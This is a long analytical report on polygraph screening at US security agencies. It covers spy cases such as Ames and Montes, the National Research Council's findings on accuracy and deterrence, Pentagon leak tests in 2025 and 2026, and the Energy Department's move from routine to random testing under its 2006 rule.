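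Investigators finally uncovered Ames through his bank records. In August 1992 they noticed that his deposits matched the dates of meetings he had held with a Soviet official in 1985, which the CIA and the FBI had authorized. The FBI opened an intensive investigation and took great care not to alert him, which would have been very hard if the CIA had suspended his access. In September 1993 agents found a copy of a note to the Russians in his household rubbish. They arrested him on 21 February 1994, and he received a life sentence.

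McSlarrow was confident that a full investigation would expose a real spy. An investigation did expose Ames, but the two CIA officers and two FBI officers who had begun working on the search in 1991 took two more years to be certain. Ames was also unusually careless, carrying classified papers out of the building in shopping bags, and he had access to every case that the Soviets had broken. An investigator with only a failed polygraph to go on might take longer, or give up.

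### Ana Montes

Ana Montes was a senior analyst of Cuban affairs at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, and spied for Cuba throughout her career there. She reportedly trained in Cuba to beat a polygraph before joining the agency in 1985, and she passed its polygraph test in 1994. No one can say whether the training helped her pass.

Montes kept her access for seven more years. In 1996 a colleague reported suspicions about her, and a security officer interviewed her and then closed the matter. She already had a passed polygraph on file, though that alone does not show that it influenced him. In 2000 the same officer learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent inside the government, and saw that the clues fitted Montes. FBI agents secretly searched her apartment and found traces of her messages with Cuban intelligence on her laptop. They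 arrested her on 21 September 2001, and a court later sentenced her to 25 years in prison. The Defense Department inspector general's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) examined how the government had handled the case.

Montes spied out of political conviction and took almost no money. The financial checks that exposed Ames would probably not have exposed her, so an agency cannot simply replace the polygraph with a review of bank accounts.

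### What a pass should allow

The cases of Ames and Montes show that a spy can pass a polygraph, but not how often this happens, because the public hears most about the spies who lasted longest. The greater danger is what officials do after someone passes. The National Research Council committee talked to polygraph and counterintelligence officials at several agencies and found a widespread belief that a person who passes is "cleared". People who pass a screening test do not normally undergo further investigation.

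The Energy Department went a step further in its Accelerated Access Authorization Program, granting some staff interim clearances before their background checks were complete, partly because they had passed a polygraph. Applicants also had to fill in a security questionnaire and undergo a check of government and credit records, psychological screening and a drug test. The polygraph pass replaced the missing investigation, at least temporarily, even though a pass is weakest as evidence when few people fail. McSlarrow told the senators that he had ordered a review of the practice because of the committee's report.

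McSlarrow rightly compared a passed polygraph to a completed background check, which shows only that investigators have found no evidence of disloyalty. He called for "defense in depth", in which many imperfect checks work together. This is sound as long as officials do not relax one check because someone has passed another. In 2002 a commission on science and security at the department's laboratories, led by John Hamre, had recommended changes in management and technology that would make espionage harder to carry out and easier to detect without screening employees. The National Research Council committee endorsed this emphasis because every available screening technique has limited accuracy.

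### Spies whom screening tests exposed

Screening tests have also exposed spies. The best-documented example is Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Russia in 1994. In a routine security review in late 1995, he did badly on questions about contact with foreign intelligence services. Investigators then examined his finances and found that unexplained deposits followed his trips abroad. The FBI arrested him in November 1996, and he pleaded guilty. Ten years earlier, Sharon Scranage, a CIA employee in Ghana, came under suspicion after a routine test on her return to the United States. She admitted passing information to a Ghanaian man with ties to his country's intelligence service.

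The agency responded to Nicholson's failed test the way the committee recommended, by looking for evidence that did not depend on the polygraph. Because of the test, he was also caught much sooner than Ames, although by then he had been selling secrets for more than a year.

McSlarrow gave the senators a longer list, without names, dates or numbers. He had seen classified summaries from other agencies that used counterintelligence-scope tests. According to him, these agencies had detected job applicants sent by foreign governments to penetrate them. Existing employees and contractors had admitted giving classified information to foreign intelligence services, being at some stage of recruitment by one, trying to contact one secretly, or seriously considering espionage. The agencies had broken up some of these relationships and stopped others before they began.

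These claims are plausible, and secrecy could explain why the details are missing. But Fienberg said his committee had heard many such anecdotes and had never received written documentation to assess them with. Most of McSlarrow's examples were admissions, which may have resulted more from the interview and people's belief in the machine than from the accuracy of the charts. Even a complete list of the spies caught would not give the test's sensitivity, because nobody knows how many other spies passed.

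### The Energy Department's results

The Energy Department published little about its own results. At the 2003 hearing, Senator Bingaman applied the committee's example to the department's workforce and estimated that testing up to 20,000 people would put about 3,000 innocent employees under further review. McSlarrow replied that the department's rate of positive results was "far smaller" than the 16 percent in the example, but he would give the numbers only in a closed session.

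Of the first 2,000 people tested, 85 (4.25 percent) had significant responses, which is still the main figure available to the public. All 85 were cleared after admitting minor infractions. The National Research Council committee understood that the department's follow-up investigations almost always cleared the person unless they had confessed to something during the examination.

These numbers show that the programme did not put one employee in six under lasting suspicion, which some of its critics had feared. They also suggest what share of spies it would have caught. If 4.25 percent of loyal employees fail, the bell-curve model used for the committee's calculations implies that the test catches about 54 percent of spies at an accuracy index (A) of 0.90, 30 percent at 0.80 and 16 percent at 0.70. If there had been two spies among the 2,000, the chance of both passing would have been about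 21 percent at an A of 0.90, 49 percent at 0.80 and 70 percent at 0.70.

The figures cannot show whether the 85 clearances were correct. All 85 people may have been loyal, as the base rate suggests. But a spy who failed the test could have admitted only to a minor lapse, such as leaving a safe unlocked, and been cleared too. If a programme clears everyone who fails but does not confess to spying, it can catch only the spies who confess.

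The figures also do not show how long the 85 people waited for a decision, whether they lost access in the meantime, or how many hours investigators spent on them, all of which an employer would need to know to judge the programme. An employer that starts a screening programme should record these things for every person who fails, and the evidence behind any decision to clear them. It should also check later whether anyone who passed or was cleared turned out to be a security risk.

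## Whether testing deters spies or draws admissions

A polygraph programme could protect secrets even if the test could not tell liars from truthful people. An employee who expects to be caught may decide not to sell a document, or may confess before the examiner has scored the charts. The National Research Council committee therefore distinguished the polygraph's validity, or how well it detects lying, from its utility, which covers deterring misconduct, drawing out admissions and reassuring the public. An agency that claims its programme has utility also needs evidence for that claim.

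### The argument for deterrence

The claim that polygraph screening deters spies depends on four conditions:

1. The would-be spy knows that a test is coming.
2. He believes that he would probably fail it, and that failing would cost him a great deal.
3. He cannot avoid the test or beat it.
4. The risk outweighs his reason for spying.

The Energy Department easily met the condition that employees know about testing, because Congress wrote the tests into public law and employees had advance notice. That notice also gave a guilty person time to prepare. But knowing about the test didn't stop Aldrich Ames, whom the CIA had already tested once when he began selling secrets in 1985.

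Convincing employees that the test catches liars is harder. Drawing on indirect evidence, the committee expected any technique to deter people and draw admissions if they think it is very likely to catch a liar and that being found deceptive would have serious consequences for them. The technique can do this even if it doesn't work, because employees only have to fear that the examiner will judge them deceptive, rightly or wrongly. That is why examiners take care over demonstrations such as the number trick. The weapons laboratories employed many sceptical scientists, who were likely to be hard to convince.

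A rough formula shows how much depends on what the would-be spy has read:

expected loss = p × q × L

Here p is the chance he gives himself of failing, q is the chance that a failure leads investigators to the truth, and L is what he would then lose. Someone who thinks that the polygraph catches nine liars in ten, and that investigators expose everyone who fails, puts p × q at 90 percent. But an agency that fails about 3 percent of its staff catches perhaps a quarter of liars (at an accuracy index of 0.80), and the Energy Department almost always cleared people who failed but did not confess. Someone who knew this, and guessed that half of all failures end in exposure, would put p × q at 12.5 percent. The test therefore deters an informed person only about as much as its accuracy and the follow-up justify, and any further deterrence depends on people overrating the test.

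A spy may also be able to beat the test, or avoid it, for instance by working at an agency that does not require one. According to the National Research Council, people can consciously alter every bodily response that the polygraph records, and there is enough research to justify concern that they can learn to do so successfully. It is unclear whether examiners who look for such countermeasures can spot them. The council's committee asked federal agencies for a classified briefing and any classified research on the subject, but these requests turned up nothing. Serious spies backed by a foreign intelligence service have the strongest incentive to beat the test and the most help, so deterrence is probably weakest for those who could do the most damage.

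Whether the risk outweighs the motive depends on the person. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba out of political conviction, may have accepted a risk that would have frightened somebody who only wanted money. Deterrence is more plausible for ordinary lapses. An employee tempted to take a classified draft home, or to tell an old colleague too much, may hold back if he expects a question about it next year.

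Despite these gaps, the committee thought it likely that screening deters some people. It reasoned that a spy has more to fear from an employer that tests than from one that doesn't, even if the tests identify few spies or none. But it was "struck by the lack of scientific evidence" about what produces or inhibits deterrence, and called for research on it.

That research would be difficult, because a spy who has been deterred leaves no trace. Suppose that over twenty years ten people at an agency would spy without testing, and five with it. The agency knows only about the spies who are caught. If three in ten are caught either way, it will count about three cases without testing and one or two with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the tests catch some spies, the number of known cases could even rise while spying falls.

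### Public doubt and official confidence

The National Research Council committee thought that polygraph screening would deter more if employees were somewhat uncertain about the threshold for failing, and considerably less if everyone knew that nobody ever failed. An agency can set a lenient threshold and still worry its staff by questioning a fair number of them further. But if it keeps its results secret to preserve this uncertainty, outsiders cannot check whether the programme works.

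Publishing the evidence on accuracy creates the same difficulty. The committee expected that evidence against the polygraph's validity would make it less useful in the long run, so its report may have made the test less frightening. An agency benefits when would-be spies believe the polygraph works, even if they are wrong. But when its security officials believe this too, they may treat a pass as proof of loyalty and relax other precautions, or spend money on testing when other uses would do more good. The committee worried more about this overconfidence among officials than about losing the deterrent effect.

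Security and counterintelligence officers take the polygraph too, so training them to doubt a passed test also teaches them that they could spy and still pass. Ames worked in counterintelligence when he began spying. An agency therefore cannot easily correct overconfidence in passed tests without making the polygraph less of a deterrent.

The Webster Commission, which reviewed FBI security in 2002, recommended wider polygraph testing at the bureau without taking an explicit position on whether the polygraph can detect lies. This fits the view that the test is valuable mainly for deterrence and admissions, and the committee did not think it contradicted the science. But the committee was troubled that the commission did not explicitly address spies who pass. If the polygraph works mainly as a threat, passing it shows little more than that the threat did not make the person confess.

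### What admissions show

The evidence that polygraph testing draws admissions is largely anecdotal. The National Research Council committee accepted that there was substantial anecdotal evidence of people confessing during examinations, but found no direct scientific evidence on the polygraph's utility. The Defense Department's count of 290 people out of 8,784 combined those who reacted to the questions with those who gave substantive information, so at most 3.3 percent told examiners anything of substance. The count does not show what they had done. McSlarrow's list of more serious admissions included no numbers.

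The Energy Department is known to have obtained only minor admissions from the 85 people with significant responses. Even a skilled interviewer might get this result, because an employee risks little by mentioning a badly wrapped report but risks life in prison by admitting espionage. An agency that counts admissions of every size will therefore collect mostly trivial ones. The committee found that the Energy Department was not the only agency to leave it unclear whether such admissions counted as successes.

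Small admissions may still be useful. If many people mention the same lapse, a security office can change the procedure that leads to it. But the office might learn the same thing from an anonymous survey, without putting anyone's access at risk.

Even when an employee makes a serious admission, the polygraph may not be the reason. Wen Ho Lee disclosed the 1988 hotel-room meeting before his first test, in December 1998, had begun. He may have spoken because he knew a test was coming, or he may have just been answering a question. The long interview before and after the recording might draw out many of the same admissions without the machine.

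A sham device could help separate these effects. In a "bogus pipeline" interrogation, the person is connected to an inert machine he believes is a polygraph. Researchers could randomly assign people to an ordinary interview, the same interview with the inert machine, or an interview with a real polygraph whose charts the examiner uses. If people admitted more with the inert machine than in the ordinary interview, belief in the machine would explain the difference. If they admitted still more with the real polygraph, the charts would also be helping to draw admissions, perhaps by showing the examiner which answers to question further.

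The committee knew of no evidence that people confess more readily with a real polygraph than with a sham one. An agency therefore cannot cite its admissions as evidence that the charts are accurate, though the lack of evidence doesn't prove that real and sham tests work equally well. Experiments comparing them would reveal little about spies, because researchers can ask volunteers only about conduct they can safely admit. An agency could not simply switch to a cheaper sham machine, because it would have to deceive its whole workforce for years, and a single examiner could end the effect by revealing the deception.

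### The Pentagon's leak tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent leak inquiries at the Pentagon can help test both claims, although they sought the sources of news stories and were not routine staff screening. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed three aides during a leak investigation that included polygraph tests, according to an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, *Pentagon accuses fired general of leaking classified intel on Iran war*. Prosecutors never charged any of the three, and one later returned to government in the office that oversees the intelligence agencies.

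The Pentagon tested a larger group in 2026, after news organisations reported that the war with Iran was running down American stocks of missiles and interceptors. In July Hegseth announced a joint task force with the Justice Department to find and prosecute leakers. In August investigators tested about 50 of the 1,500 to 2,000 people on the Joint Staff, which coordinates military plans and operations. *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests*, by Swan, Entous and Haberman in The New York Times, reports that these officers and civilians were asked whether they had disclosed classified information to the press and whether they had provided information about munitions stocks. People familiar with the effort thought it was also meant to deter others from talking to journalists, according to Hindustan Times' *Lie detectors, 50 officials and a leak hunt*, which summarised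 the Times report.

The only known result for the group comes from two unnamed officials, who said that nobody had failed the questions about leaks, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*. If they were right, the test was probably very easy to pass. At a threshold that fails 16 percent of truthful people, the chance that 50 truthful people would all pass is about 1 in 6,000. At a threshold that fails 1 percent, the chance is about 60 percent, but most liars would pass too. Examiners may also have counted only the reactions that people could not explain. The result therefore did little to clear anyone, and news that nobody had failed could only weaken deterrence.

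In late October Hegseth dismissed Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Joint Staff's head of strategy, plans and policy. An unnamed Pentagon official told reporters that Sylvia had failed three polygraph tests. *Fired general admitted to leaking classified Iran and Ukraine info, report says* (Caputo and Novelly, 2026) cites a US official who put the number at four. It is not publicly known whether he was among the people tested in August.

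Sylvia's case appears to show a polygraph drawing an admission. After failing the tests, he acknowledged misconduct in two recorded interviews, according to *Fired general accused of being source for Wall Street Journal, NYT* (Caputo, 2026). Investigators wrote in an internal report that he had used notes from a secret document to brief a Wall Street Journal reporter on aid to Ukraine. He also told them he had deleted his messages with the reporter, and gave them his phone to examine.

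Two Pentagon sources disputed that Sylvia had leaked classified information, and The New York Times reported that he denied sharing any, according to CBS News' *Pentagon disclosure about fired general's failed polygraph may have violated privacy laws*. People familiar with the case told The Washington Post that he may have spoken in general terms to avoid disclosing secrets, as senior officers routinely do, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's Secret Plot Against Top General Exposed*. By mid-November the military was preparing charges but had not brought any. It is unclear what investigators knew before the tests, so people outside the inquiry cannot judge how much he would have admitted in an ordinary interview.

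The case is poor evidence that polygraphs deter leaks. Senior officials often take polygraphs every few years to keep their access, and the Pentagon had used them in its 2025 inquiry. If the internal report is correct, Sylvia still shared information with a reporter in both 2025 and 2026. Investigators also wrote that he was "comfortable with what he told Gordon [the Journal's reporter] about Ukraine assistance". If he saw nothing wrong with the conversation, he had little reason to fear a polygraph question about it.

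His dismissal may deter other officers more than the August tests did, because it showed them that failing a test could end in dismissal. It may also discourage them from lawful conversations with reporters. Some lawyers told CBS News that the Pentagon official had broken federal privacy law by disclosing Sylvia's results. Frank Rosenblatt, president of the National Institute of Military Justice, disagreed about the law but objected to the use of "unreliable junk information" in place of evidence. O'Neill, who spent 27 years at the CIA, called the tests "more theater than fact" in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026). Even if that is right, the tests can still frighten people, whether or not they have leaked anything.

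Leaks to the press are easier to count than espionage because they end in published stories. A researcher could compare how often classified details appeared in the news before and after August 2026. But in the year before that, the Pentagon had also restricted reporters' access to the building and set up the task force, so a drop in such stories would not show how much the polygraph contributed.

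## The scientists' objections and the rewriting of the rule

By the autumn of 1999, three years before the National Research Council committee reported, scientists at the weapons laboratories had made most of the arguments against polygraph screening. The Department of Energy rejected nearly all of these arguments. It conceded in stages between 2003 and 2006, and its final rule ended routine tests but kept random ones.

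### The protests of 1999

*DOE lie-detector tests for employees criticized* (Saldarini, 1999) reports that more than 300 nuclear weapons designers at Los Alamos signed a petition calling the tests unreliable. The Society of Professional Scientists and Engineers, an employee organisation at the laboratories, had publicly opposed polygraphs in August, according to the Los Alamos Study Group (LASG), an advocacy group. Sandia's director, Paul Robinson, asked his senior scientists and engineers for their views, and they advised against screening.

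The Department of Energy heard objections in person at Livermore, Sandia and Los Alamos and in Washington between 14 and 22 September. It counted 87 speakers and 105 written comments. Saldarini reported that nearly all the scientists who spoke were critical. At Livermore each speaker had five minutes, and only the officials on the panel could ask questions. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson took a polygraph test on the day of the Livermore hearing, with no reported problems.

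The campaign had some effect. In October 1999 officials said that Richardson would test about 1,000 people across the laboratories instead of more than 5,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Lab Polygraph Quotas Are Cut Sharply* (1999). By September 2000 the department's head of counterintelligence put the number at 868, according to Government Executive's *Agencies, employees spar over lie detector tests* (2000). Heather Wilson, a Republican congresswoman from New Mexico who generally supported polygraphs for counterintelligence, complained that the department had acted "for public relations reasons rather than security". In October 2000 Congress widened the mandate again.

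### Whether the test could find spies

The department opened the Livermore hearing with a briefing on accuracy. Gordon Barland of the Department of Defense Polygraph Institute conceded that the polygraph's precise accuracy was controversial and might always be, because researchers have nothing more accurate to measure it against. According to the Department of Energy's transcript, he then cited three mock screening studies with 208 volunteers. Examiners could not decide in 6 percent of cases. In the rest, they were right about 93 percent of the guilty volunteers and 94 percent of the innocent ones. An unfinished field study had produced lower figures, 72 percent for people who were lying and 87 percent for truthful people, with 11 percent of results inconclusive.

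Barland was probably describing the institute's trials of the Test for Espionage and Sabotage, in which researchers dropped some innocent volunteers who failed but then explained their reactions. The scientists could accept his figures and still object, because with ten spies among 10,000 employees, a test that accurate would catch about nine spies and fail about 600 loyal employees. At the field study's rates, it would catch about seven spies and fail about 1,300 loyal employees.

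*Polygraphs and Security* (1999), by a panel of Sandia's Senior Scientists and Engineers, made the same argument with its own numbers. The panel accepted 90 percent accuracy as a reasonable expectation for well-controlled tests about a known event, but found no adequate studies of screening. It then considered a hypothetical group of 5,000 employees, 50 of them "subversives", and a test that was 90 percent accurate for both subversives and innocent employees. The test would catch 45 of the 50 subversives and flag 495 innocent people, so almost 92 percent of those flagged would be innocent. The assumption that one employee in a hundred was a subversive favored the polygraph. If the figure were one in a thousand, the test would flag about 111 innocent people for each guilty one instead of 11.

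The department intended to avoid this by failing very few people. The Sandia panel reported that it expected about 2 percent of tests to be positive, and pointed out that an agency that limits failures to an arbitrary number will also let guilty people through. Under the bell-curve model, a test that 2 percent of loyal people fail would catch about 40 percent of spies at an accuracy index (A) of 0.90, and about 19 percent at 0.80.

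Scientists also argued that trained spies could beat the test. Department officials acknowledged that foreign agents had done so, but replied that countermeasures are much harder to use in real life than in a laboratory and that examiners learn to detect them. They offered no figures for how often examiners succeed. They did not answer the general question of validity, citing Congress's mandate. Munroe (1999), writing from Los Alamos in *A Critique of the New DOE Polygraph Policy*, complained that most of the department's document dismissed comments as having no merit, while the fundamental question was "pushed aside".

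John Browne, the director of Los Alamos, told employees that a polygraph test could not by itself determine guilt or innocence. He wrote that anyone who failed would face a more thorough investigation to decide whether they should return to their job, be laid off or lose access to classified information.

### Careers, consent and loyalty

The scientists feared that an investigation could damage a person's career even if it cleared them. Senator Jeff Bingaman said that the employee and the department would have to prove a negative "to a skeptical press and a partisan Congress". The Sandia panel added that moving someone from classified to unclassified work, as the department planned, did not solve the problem, because the move would stay on the person's record and could stall their career at the laboratory. Senator Pete Domenici asked Richardson to complete plans for handling false positives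 before large-scale testing began.

The department relied on its ban on punishing anyone for a test result alone, but the Sandia panel wanted outsiders to be able to check whether the procedure was harder on some ethnic groups, ages or sexes. The panel asked the department to publish statistics on everyone who failed, refused, stopped the test or received no opinion, along with demographic information about the examiners. The department released very little of this, so nobody outside it can say how truthful people fared after failing.

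Some commenters called the tests an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, or forced self-incrimination under the Fifth. Department officials replied that nobody could be tested without consenting, that employees could consult a lawyer, and that courts generally do not admit polygraph results in criminal trials. Many commenters objected to calling the test voluntary when people who refused could lose their access or their jobs. The department answered that sensitive jobs carry many such conditions. That may settle the legal point, but such consent is weak evidence that employees accept the test.

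The objectors won more on privacy and health. Some feared that examiners would eventually ask lifestyle questions about private conduct, and the department assured them that it could not add such questions without taking public comment and amending the rule. It also added to its original proposal an exception for people whose medical treatment or medication would rule out a test.

In at least ten comments, employees said that the rule showed a lack of trust. Some cited their military service or their scientific work on the nuclear deterrent as evidence of loyalty. Officials saw no material difference between the polygraph and the background checks, financial monitoring and drug tests that laboratory staff already accepted. However, the polygraph was the only one of these measures in which people who had passed all the others had to show that they were not spies. One employee suggested on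 a Los Alamos electronic bulletin board that the laboratory offer an optional course in passing the test, so that staff could carry on as before and "thumb our noses at Congress".

Steven Aftergood, who directed the Project on Government Secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), criticized the policy as inconsistent in his *Statement of Steven Aftergood* (1999) to the Washington hearing and in his comments to Saldarini. Staff of the congressional oversight committees had access to nuclear weapons information but did not have to take the test, and neither the State Department nor the National Security Council required it. The Energy Department could not change that, but after several people objected, it deleted the draft rule's exemption for presidential appointees who had passed a full FBI background investigation.

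The critics also proposed spending the money on more background investigations, checks on foreign payments into employees' accounts, better computer security, and magnetic tape on classified documents to detect anyone carrying them out. Department officials called such measures "exceedingly intrusive" if applied to everyone, and considered the polygraph narrower. Their objection is reasonable for monitoring bank accounts, but not for tape on documents or controls on copying files, which would have bothered honest employees very little and might have stopped Wen Ho Lee from moving weapons codes onto an open network.

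### Reported and measured effects on staffing

Commenters predicted that the laboratories would lose so many scientists that the nuclear deterrent would suffer. The public evidence on this is reports and impressions, and it includes no measurement of hiring or departures that separates the polygraph's effect from other causes.

*Polygraph Bill Raises Concerns* (Hoffman, 2000) reported that several scientists had given up weapons work at Los Alamos in 1999. Domenici said many employees had told him they were unsure about staying in national security programmes if they had to take the tests. In a November 2000 press story reproduced by FAS (2000), Aftergood said he knew that the polygraph had affected the recruitment of scientists across the department and thought it had probably affected retention, but he gave no numbers. McSlarrow, the deputy energy secretary, told the Senate in 2003 that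 he knew of a couple of people who had chosen other work within the nuclear complex to avoid the test. He assumed that someone had turned down a job because of it, but he saw no sign that the workforce had become unable to do its work.

Even a sharp rise in resignations in 2000 would not have shown how many were due to the polygraph, because the laboratories had other problems at the same time. That year Maureen McCarthy, the chief scientist of the National Nuclear Security Administration (the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons programme), said that recent events had "taken a toll". According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the causes she listed for Los Alamos were security problems, a forest fire, new rules on information, uncertain budgets and a decade of confusion about the laboratories' mission. Two hard drives containing nuclear weapons information had also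 gone missing there and later been found, and the angry reaction in Congress increased talk of leaving.

The department's defence was no better supported by data. Its officials pointed out that its recruiting troubles were older than the polygraph rule, since a commission on nuclear weapons expertise had said in March 1999 that the department was in a war for talent with private companies. They also noted that the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency hired excellent scientists despite using polygraphs. But a scientist considering a job at the CIA knows about the test beforehand and can decide not to apply, while the department was changing the terms of employment for many of the laboratories' scientists in the middle of their careers.

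The laboratories could have measured the effect fairly cheaply by comparing resignations and transfers among people in tested positions with those among similar staff in untested positions at the same laboratory, before and after 1999. Both groups lived through the same fire and budget troubles. The laboratories could also have asked candidates who turned down job offers why they did so. An employer planning a screening programme can make the first comparison only if it starts recording resignations and transfers before it announces the programme.

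### The proposal to change nothing

In 2002 the department received two reports that advised against relying on the polygraph, one from a National Research Council committee and the other from the Hamre Commission. Fienberg, who chaired the council's committee, told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that the Hamre Commission had recommended management and technical changes instead of relying on employee screening.

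McSlarrow read the defence authorization act for fiscal 2002 to mean that Congress's earlier mandates no longer bound the department in writing a new rule. On 14 April 2003 the department nevertheless proposed to keep the existing programme. Spencer Abraham, who had succeeded Richardson as energy secretary, thought this appropriate for now, given the war in Iraq, the fight against terrorism and the general security situation, but he left open the possibility of later changes and invited comments.

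Most of the comments were critical, according to the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2005). Commenters especially objected to testing people when no event or other good cause prompted it, and some recommended random tests instead. Managers at the weapons laboratories joined the critics this time, worried about morale and recruitment. The department had said that its first priority was deterrence and detection, and its second was limiting the harm from false positives and false negatives. Fienberg argued that its top concern should have been spies who pass, because passing lets them keep their access.

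### The hearing of September 2003

Domenici, who chaired the Senate energy committee, learned the night before its hearing on 4 September that the department had changed its position. McSlarrow told the senators that the National Research Council's report had persuaded him, though probably not as fully as its authors would have liked. He said he would recommend cutting the number of people subject to mandatory tests from more than 20,000 to about 4,500.

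To choose the 4,500, he looked for information so valuable that protecting it would justify a test with known faults. He settled on Top Secret information, which the government defines as information whose disclosure could cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. Probably fewer than 1,000 people across the department needed continuing access to its own Top Secret information. The mandatory tests would also cover everyone in counterintelligence, the intelligence offices and Special Access Programs, and managers could add others whose access carried the highest risk.

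The plan removed the blanket polygraph requirement for people in the two reliability programmes, which were then merging into one Human Reliability Program. Congress had put the first of these programmes under the mandate in 1999. Many of these people were responsible for nuclear materials and rarely saw the most sensitive secrets, so McSlarrow argued that a test meant to protect classified information did not suit them. The department had rejected a similar argument from commenters in 1999.

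About 6,000 other people would enter a pool for random testing. They included system administrators on classified networks and people with routine access to certain data on weapon vulnerabilities and on the features that control a weapon's use. McSlarrow wanted to test only as many of them as were needed to deter leaks.

Bingaman thought the new plan was better but illogical. He said the National Research Council committee had found the polygraph unreliable for screening, and the department had responded by continuing to screen people, "but not as much". He guessed that the department would test about 5,000 people every five years, which would produce 800 false positives at the 16 percent rate in the committee's example. At the 4.25 percent rate of the department's first 2,000 tests, there would be about 210. Ellen Tauscher, a congresswoman from California, told the senators in a written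 statement that the total mattered little to a scientist whose career one false positive could ruin.

McSlarrow accepted that testing fewer people would reduce the problem of false positives but not remove it. But he argued that the department had dealt with the problem if a false positive only took up some investigators' time and never led to a decision against the employee. Bingaman replied that morale would still suffer. McSlarrow agreed, and said that the department's leaders would have to convince staff that they meant what they said about test results. He also suggested letting employees complain about examiners to someone outside the counterintelligence office, and reviewing the programme within two years.

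Asked whether there was reliable evidence that the polygraph deters anyone, McSlarrow said, "I do not think we know that", although his own impression was that the effect was significant. Bingaman's impression, from talking to people at the laboratories, was that the polygraph deterred as many people from working there as it deterred spies. Fienberg said his committee's views had ranged from belief in a deterrent effect that nobody could quantify to belief that there was none.

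### The precedent of 1953

Bingaman also reminded McSlarrow that the Energy Department's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had tried polygraph screening and abandoned it. McSlarrow had not looked at that episode. Fienberg knew about it from documents, some only recently declassified, that the historian Ken Alder had shown him.

In the 1940s the commission had begun testing employees at Oak Ridge, a Tennessee site dating from the wartime bomb project. Leonarde Keeler, a pioneer of the polygraph, ran the first couple of hundred tests. Within six months the programme covered all the major employees, and eventually an outside contractor regularly tested well over 5,000 people. Keeler got nine people to admit stealing nuclear material. According to Fienberg, a longer review found that these admissions were a hoax and that nobody had taken anything.

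By 1952 the protests were so strong that the commission appointed five scientists to review the programme. Fienberg described them as friendly to the polygraph, and they considered it valuable, but they found major problems with how the commission was using it. Senator Wayne Morse spoke at length against the tests. The commission withdrew the programme in March 1953, and Bingaman quoted its finding that false positives were harmful "to employee morale, personnel recruitment, lab and public relations".

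Fienberg told the story from memory and from partly declassified papers, so its details may not be exact. But if the nine admissions were false, they raise a doubt about the utility of screening that the later programme's statistics did not address. Security officials treat an admission as the part of a polygraph examination that needs no further proof, yet at Oak Ridge an investigation was needed to show that the admissions were worthless.

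### From 4,500 routine tests to none

On 7 January 2005 the department published the plan as a formal proposal, with mandatory tests for about 4,500 people and a random testing programme. The department argued that the National Research Council committee had rejected only the use of polygraph results as the sole basis for decisions. This reading was too narrow, because investigating people who fail does nothing to find spies who pass. Fienberg had told the senators that he and the department still disagreed about screening.

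Only ten sources commented this time, and nobody spoke at the public hearing in Washington. In 1999, 87 people had spoken at four hearings, three of them at the laboratories. Employees may have been tired of the argument, or less worried because the plan would test far fewer of them. Nine of the ten comments on the proposal's polygraph tests were hostile.

The final rule appeared on 29 September 2006 and took effect on 30 October. It went further than the proposal by ending mandatory polygraph tests for the 4,500 as well. The Department of Energy (2006) explained this large step only briefly, as consistent with the National Research Council's report and with the practices of the intelligence agencies. The second reason is puzzling, since the department had pointed out in 1999 that the CIA and the National Security Agency use polygraphs for screening. Officials refused to drop the polygraph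 altogether, arguing that Congress had ordered a new polygraph programme despite knowing about the scientific controversy.

| Stage | Routine polygraph tests | Random polygraph tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in force from January 2000, as Congress extended it | Potentially more than 20,000 people, at least every five years | No random programme |
| Proposal of April 2003 | Unchanged | No random programme |
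| Plan of September 2003 and proposal of January 2005 | About 4,500 people, at least every five years | A pool that McSlarrow put at about 6,000 |
| Rule in force from October 2006 | None | A wide pool, with no fixed share to be tested |

### What the 2006 rule requires

The rule is part 709 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. As far as is publicly known, it has not changed in substance between 2006 and 2026, but anyone relying on it would need to check the current Code for amendments.

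Part 709 replaced the routine polygraph with a "counterintelligence evaluation". Officials review a person's security file and other relevant information the department already holds. People need an evaluation before they get access, and another at least every five years, if they:

- work in an intelligence or counterintelligence office, or report to one, and have access to its information, sources or methods;
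- have access to sensitive compartmented information;
- have access to a Special Access Program outside intelligence that the secretary has designated;
- have regular and routine access to Top Secret data on nuclear weapons or nuclear materials;
- have regular and routine access to other Top Secret national security information;
- hold a post that a manager has designated after a risk assessment, with the secretary's approval, in the secretary's office, the Human Reliability Program, the National Nuclear Security Administration or the department's security office.

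"Regular and routine" means more than twice in a calendar quarter without needing further permission.

The department can require a polygraph test in five situations:

1. The evaluation turns up "foreign nexus" issues, meaning specific signs that the person has hidden or unreported relationships with foreign powers, organisations or terrorists, or is involved in other hostile activity on their behalf.
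2. The department assigns an employee to work involving another agency that requires a polygraph for access.
3. The department sends an employee to another agency, and that agency asks for a test.
4. The employee's name comes up in a random selection.
5. A specific incident with a possible foreign connection calls for a test about that incident.

Screening questions still cover only the six counterintelligence topics of the old rule, and examiners still may not ask about thoughts, beliefs or unrelated conduct.

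### How much screening survived

The new rule ended general screening of applicants, who now face a test only if their evaluation raises a foreign nexus issue, but it only partly ended general screening of employees. In three of the five situations, the department doesn't need to suspect the person of anything. An employee may have to take the test because of a new assignment, or because a computer picked their name. The department nevertheless announced that it was eliminating polygraph tests "for general screening of applicants for employment and incumbent employees without specific cause", and the Congressional Research Service described the change in the same way.

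The pool for random selection is wider than the group evaluated every five years. It also includes staff in the department's oversight, security and emergency offices, people who regularly see information on weapon vulnerabilities, control features or improvised nuclear devices, and administrators of classified computer systems. Everyone in the pool is equally likely to be selected each time, whether or not they have just taken a test. Under the rule, a random evaluation "will include" a polygraph, but the rule does not set the number of people to be selected. Statisticians in the department's Energy Information Administration designed the selection method.

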